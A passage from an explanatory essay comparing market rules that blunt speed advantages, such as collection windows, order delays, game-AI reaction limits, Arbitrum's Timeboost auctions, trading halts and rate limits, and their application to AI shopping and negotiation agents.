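| 10 seconds | 59% | 41% |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 50% |

A five-second window barely helps, because the slower shop still misses it 43% of the time. The window has to be long enough for nearly all of the slower shop's replies to arrive.

Shuffling the offers gives each shop an equal chance of being listed first, but it doesn't remove the buyer's bias toward the first offer. An agent that always picks the first offer will miss the cheaper one half the time. If each shop's price is random between $600 and $700, that agent will pay $650 on average, while an agent that compares both offers and picks the cheaper one will pay about $633.

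Bansal and colleagues did not test a collection window in Magentic Marketplace, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. The closest evidence is Kireyev's hotel experiment, which suggests that most newer models could compare the collected offers fairly consistently.

Sellers could get around a window in several ways. A shop could send ten offers under different names to get ten places in the shuffle, so the marketplace would have to verify identities. A shop could also make an offer that expires before the window closes, unless the rules require offers to stay open until then.

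If sellers can see one another's offers, a fast agent can wait until the last second and undercut the best offer by a cent. Keeping offers sealed prevents this. Another solution is to extend the deadline after each new offer. In 2002, the economists Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels compared eBay's auctions, which ended at a fixed time, with Amazon's, which continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Last-minute bidding was much more common on eBay.

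### Delaying orders

An exchange can instead keep trading continuously but delay incoming orders. IEX, a US stock exchange, sends them through a coil of optical fibre about 60 kilometres long, which takes 350 microseconds. The delay applies to everyone, so it doesn't help a market maker trying to cancel a quote. It does protect orders whose prices IEX updates itself, because IEX can change those prices while a sniper's order is still in the coil.

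Edwin Hu, then an economist at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), studied IEX's change to a full exchange in 2016 and found no harm to spreads across the wider market and some signs of improvement. However, IEX had already used the delay when it was a private trading venue, so the study doesn't isolate the delay's effect. IEX still handles only a few per cent of US share trading.

Other exchanges delay only orders that would trade against an existing quote, so market makers can cancel their quotes without waiting. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015 and exempted certain orders that post new quotes.

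The delay on Alpha protects market makers from snipers, but it also lets them back out of trades with ordinary investors. Suppose a pension fund buys shares on several exchanges at once. A market maker on Alpha can see the purchases elsewhere and cancel its offer before the fund's delayed order arrives. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found that market makers on Alpha lost less to price changes while trading costs across the Canadian market rose. Researchers at the Bank of Canada (2018) found no effect on market-wide costs. In 2020, the SEC rejected a similar four-millisecond delay at Cboe's EDGA exchange because Cboe hadn't shown that the delay treated traders fairly.

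Random delays make the order of arrival less predictable. Wah and colleagues report that by 2015 the currency platform ParFX was delaying every order by 20 to 80 milliseconds, while its rival EBS grouped orders into batches lasting a random one to three milliseconds. They give no measurements of either rule's effect on spreads or volume.

If each order gets its own delay, spread evenly over a range of w milliseconds, an order with a head start of d milliseconds stays ahead with probability

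1 − ½ · (1 − d ÷ w)²

The trading platform ParFX delays each order by a random time within a 60-millisecond range. An order that arrives 79 microseconds before a rival's is therefore processed first 50.1% of the time, and one that arrives five milliseconds before is processed first 58% of the time. A trader could improve these odds by sending several copies of an order, because a single order waits 50 milliseconds on average, while the quickest of ten copies waits an average of 25.5 milliseconds. The platform could prevent this by giving all of a trader's copies the same delay.

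Random delays are impractical for language-model agents whose response times differ by many seconds. If a marketplace added a random delay of zero to sixty seconds to each reply, Ben's agent, which takes 5.5 seconds, would still reply before Ana's, which takes 31 seconds, 83% of the time.

### Equal reaction times in games

Developers have set explicit limits on how fast game-playing programs may react. In 2018, OpenAI raised the reaction time of OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, from 80 to 200 milliseconds. The company saw no change in how the program played and attributed the program's strength to teamwork. A version with an average reaction time of about 217 milliseconds beat the world champions in April 2019. Critics objected that the program read exact positions and health values from the game's data, while people had to find them on a screen.

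DeepMind's AlphaStar caused a sharper dispute in January 2019 by beating two professional players of StarCraft II, a strategy game, in all ten recorded matches. DeepMind pointed out that the program averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. But it acted much faster in short bursts. Its limit was 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, so it could save up 50 actions and use them in a second or two of a decisive battle. Its actions were also more precise than a person's, and it could see all the visible parts of the map at once.

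In the version of its StarCraft II program AlphaStar published in October 2019, DeepMind restricted the view to something like a player's camera and allowed at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. A professional player who was advising DeepMind considered this fair. AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of human players, so it didn't need superhuman speed to beat most people.

A negotiation platform could similarly hold every reply until 31 seconds had passed. This would end Ben's speed advantage, but his agent could use the wait to reason more than Ana's. To prevent that, the platform would also have to limit reasoning, which is hard to enforce when each agent runs on its owner's servers.

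### Selling priority

A market can sell priority to one participant. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, began auctioning priority in April 2025 through a system called Timeboost. Every minute, bidders submit sealed bids for an "express lane". The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For the next minute, everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds. The aim was to replace spending on speed with payments to the organisation that governs Arbitrum.

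Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, analysed 494,608 of these auctions, in data they later extended to April 2026. Three bidders won 99.74% of them: the trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute, and Kairos, a company that resells access. The buyers mainly used the lane to exploit price differences between exchanges on Arbitrum and conventional cryptocurrency exchanges.

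The auctions raised about $7.1 million, or roughly $14 per round, but resale then weakened the competition that kept prices up. In February 2026, Kairos introduced a service that let Selini and Wintermute pay per transaction, and they began using it instead of bidding regularly. From then on, Kairos won about 91% of rounds, and the average price fell from $10–$30 to $5.65. When only one bidder is serious, the second-highest bid can be very low.

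Timeboost didn't end wasteful attempts either. About 30% of express-lane transactions failed, though the network's overall failure rate fell slightly, from 13.8% before the launch to 12.6% afterwards. Messias and Ferreira Torres suggest that shorter rounds might attract more bidders, since auction winners used the lane in only about 11% of the blocks they controlled.

But profits in a shorter round may be harder to predict. *TimeBoost* (2025) finds that bids predict average profits over longer periods fairly well, but predict profits in a particular minute poorly. A firm that bids all day can let its errors average out, but an occasional bidder can't, so this uncertainty may also favour large firms.

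A marketplace for shopping agents could make a lot of money by selling the first position. Suppose the two shops each earn $40 per laptop sold and the buyer takes the first offer 90% of the time and the second offer otherwise. Being first raises a shop's chance of a sale from 10% to 90%, which is worth $32 per enquiry. If both shops bid that amount, the winner pays the marketplace $32 and each shop is left with an average of $4 per enquiry. The marketplace would then have a reason to keep buyers' agents biased toward the first offer.

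### Halts, rate limits and confirmation periods

Rules can also stop activity long enough for people to catch up. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, do so again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Since the Flash Crash, they have paused trading in individual shares for at least five minutes when the price stays at a set limit for 15 seconds.

Traders who expect a trading halt may race to sell before it begins. If an index is down 4.8% and trading will stop at 5%, anyone who needs to sell that day has a reason to sell immediately, and those sales push the index closer to the limit. Fast traders are the most likely to sell before the halt.

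In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes if the market moved 5% and closed it for the day if the move reached 7%. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four trading days. On the second occasion, it reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening, and regulators suspended the rule. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) show in a theoretical model that a halt can make prices more volatile as they approach the limit. But Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so the episode doesn't show how much the rule contributed to the fall.

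A rate limit avoids this rush because it doesn't depend on the price. If a shop limits its agent to one sale a minute, an agent that could act every 5.5 seconds can make at most 60 bad sales an hour instead of about 650. An operator can get round a limit on each agent by running more copies, so the limit should apply to the principal or the account. The limit's period also matters, as AlphaStar's bursts showed. A limit of 1,440 sales a day averages one a minute but allows all of them in the first few hours.

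A confirmation period makes a deal binding only after a delay, during which the principal can cancel. EU law already gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. But the right to cancel is valuable even to a buyer who has made no mistake. Suppose Ana's agent agrees to pay the market price of $620, which is equally likely to rise or fall by $20 before the deal becomes final. If it falls, Ana can cancel and buy elsewhere for $600. The right to cancel is worth $10 to her on average, and sellers might raise their prices to cover it. A marketplace could limit this by charging a small cancellation fee or allowing cancellation only when the agent exceeded its instructions.

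### Choosing a rule

The rules address different effects of speed, and a rule that suits one can be useless or harmful for another.

| Effect of speed | Suitable rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The first acceptable offer wins | Sealed offers, collected and shuffled | Sellers can use several identities |
| Fast traders snipe outdated quotes | Short batch auctions | Traders may not move to a new market |
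| Fast agents dominate a discussion | An equal limit on messages | Agents can write longer messages |
| The faster bargainer gets better terms | Equal reply times | Faster models can reason more while they wait |
| A faster pricing program softens competition | Random repricing delays, perhaps | The evidence comes mostly from simulations |
| People can't intervene in time | Limits on rate and total value | Operators can spread activity over several accounts |

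Requiring competing shops to change their prices at the same time could backfire, as it may have done with petrol in Western Australia. The table leaves out selling priority because that keeps the advantage of speed in place and only changes who receives the money.

As of late 2026, no regulator or major agent protocol appears to have adopted batch auctions, collection windows or equal reply times specifically for AI agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, lets users sign instructions with a price limit and an expiry date. These restrict what an agent may buy and for how long, but the agent can still accept the first offer that meets the conditions. Agents that trade shares are subject to the exchanges' halts and order limits, which apply to every order, whatever kind of program sent it.
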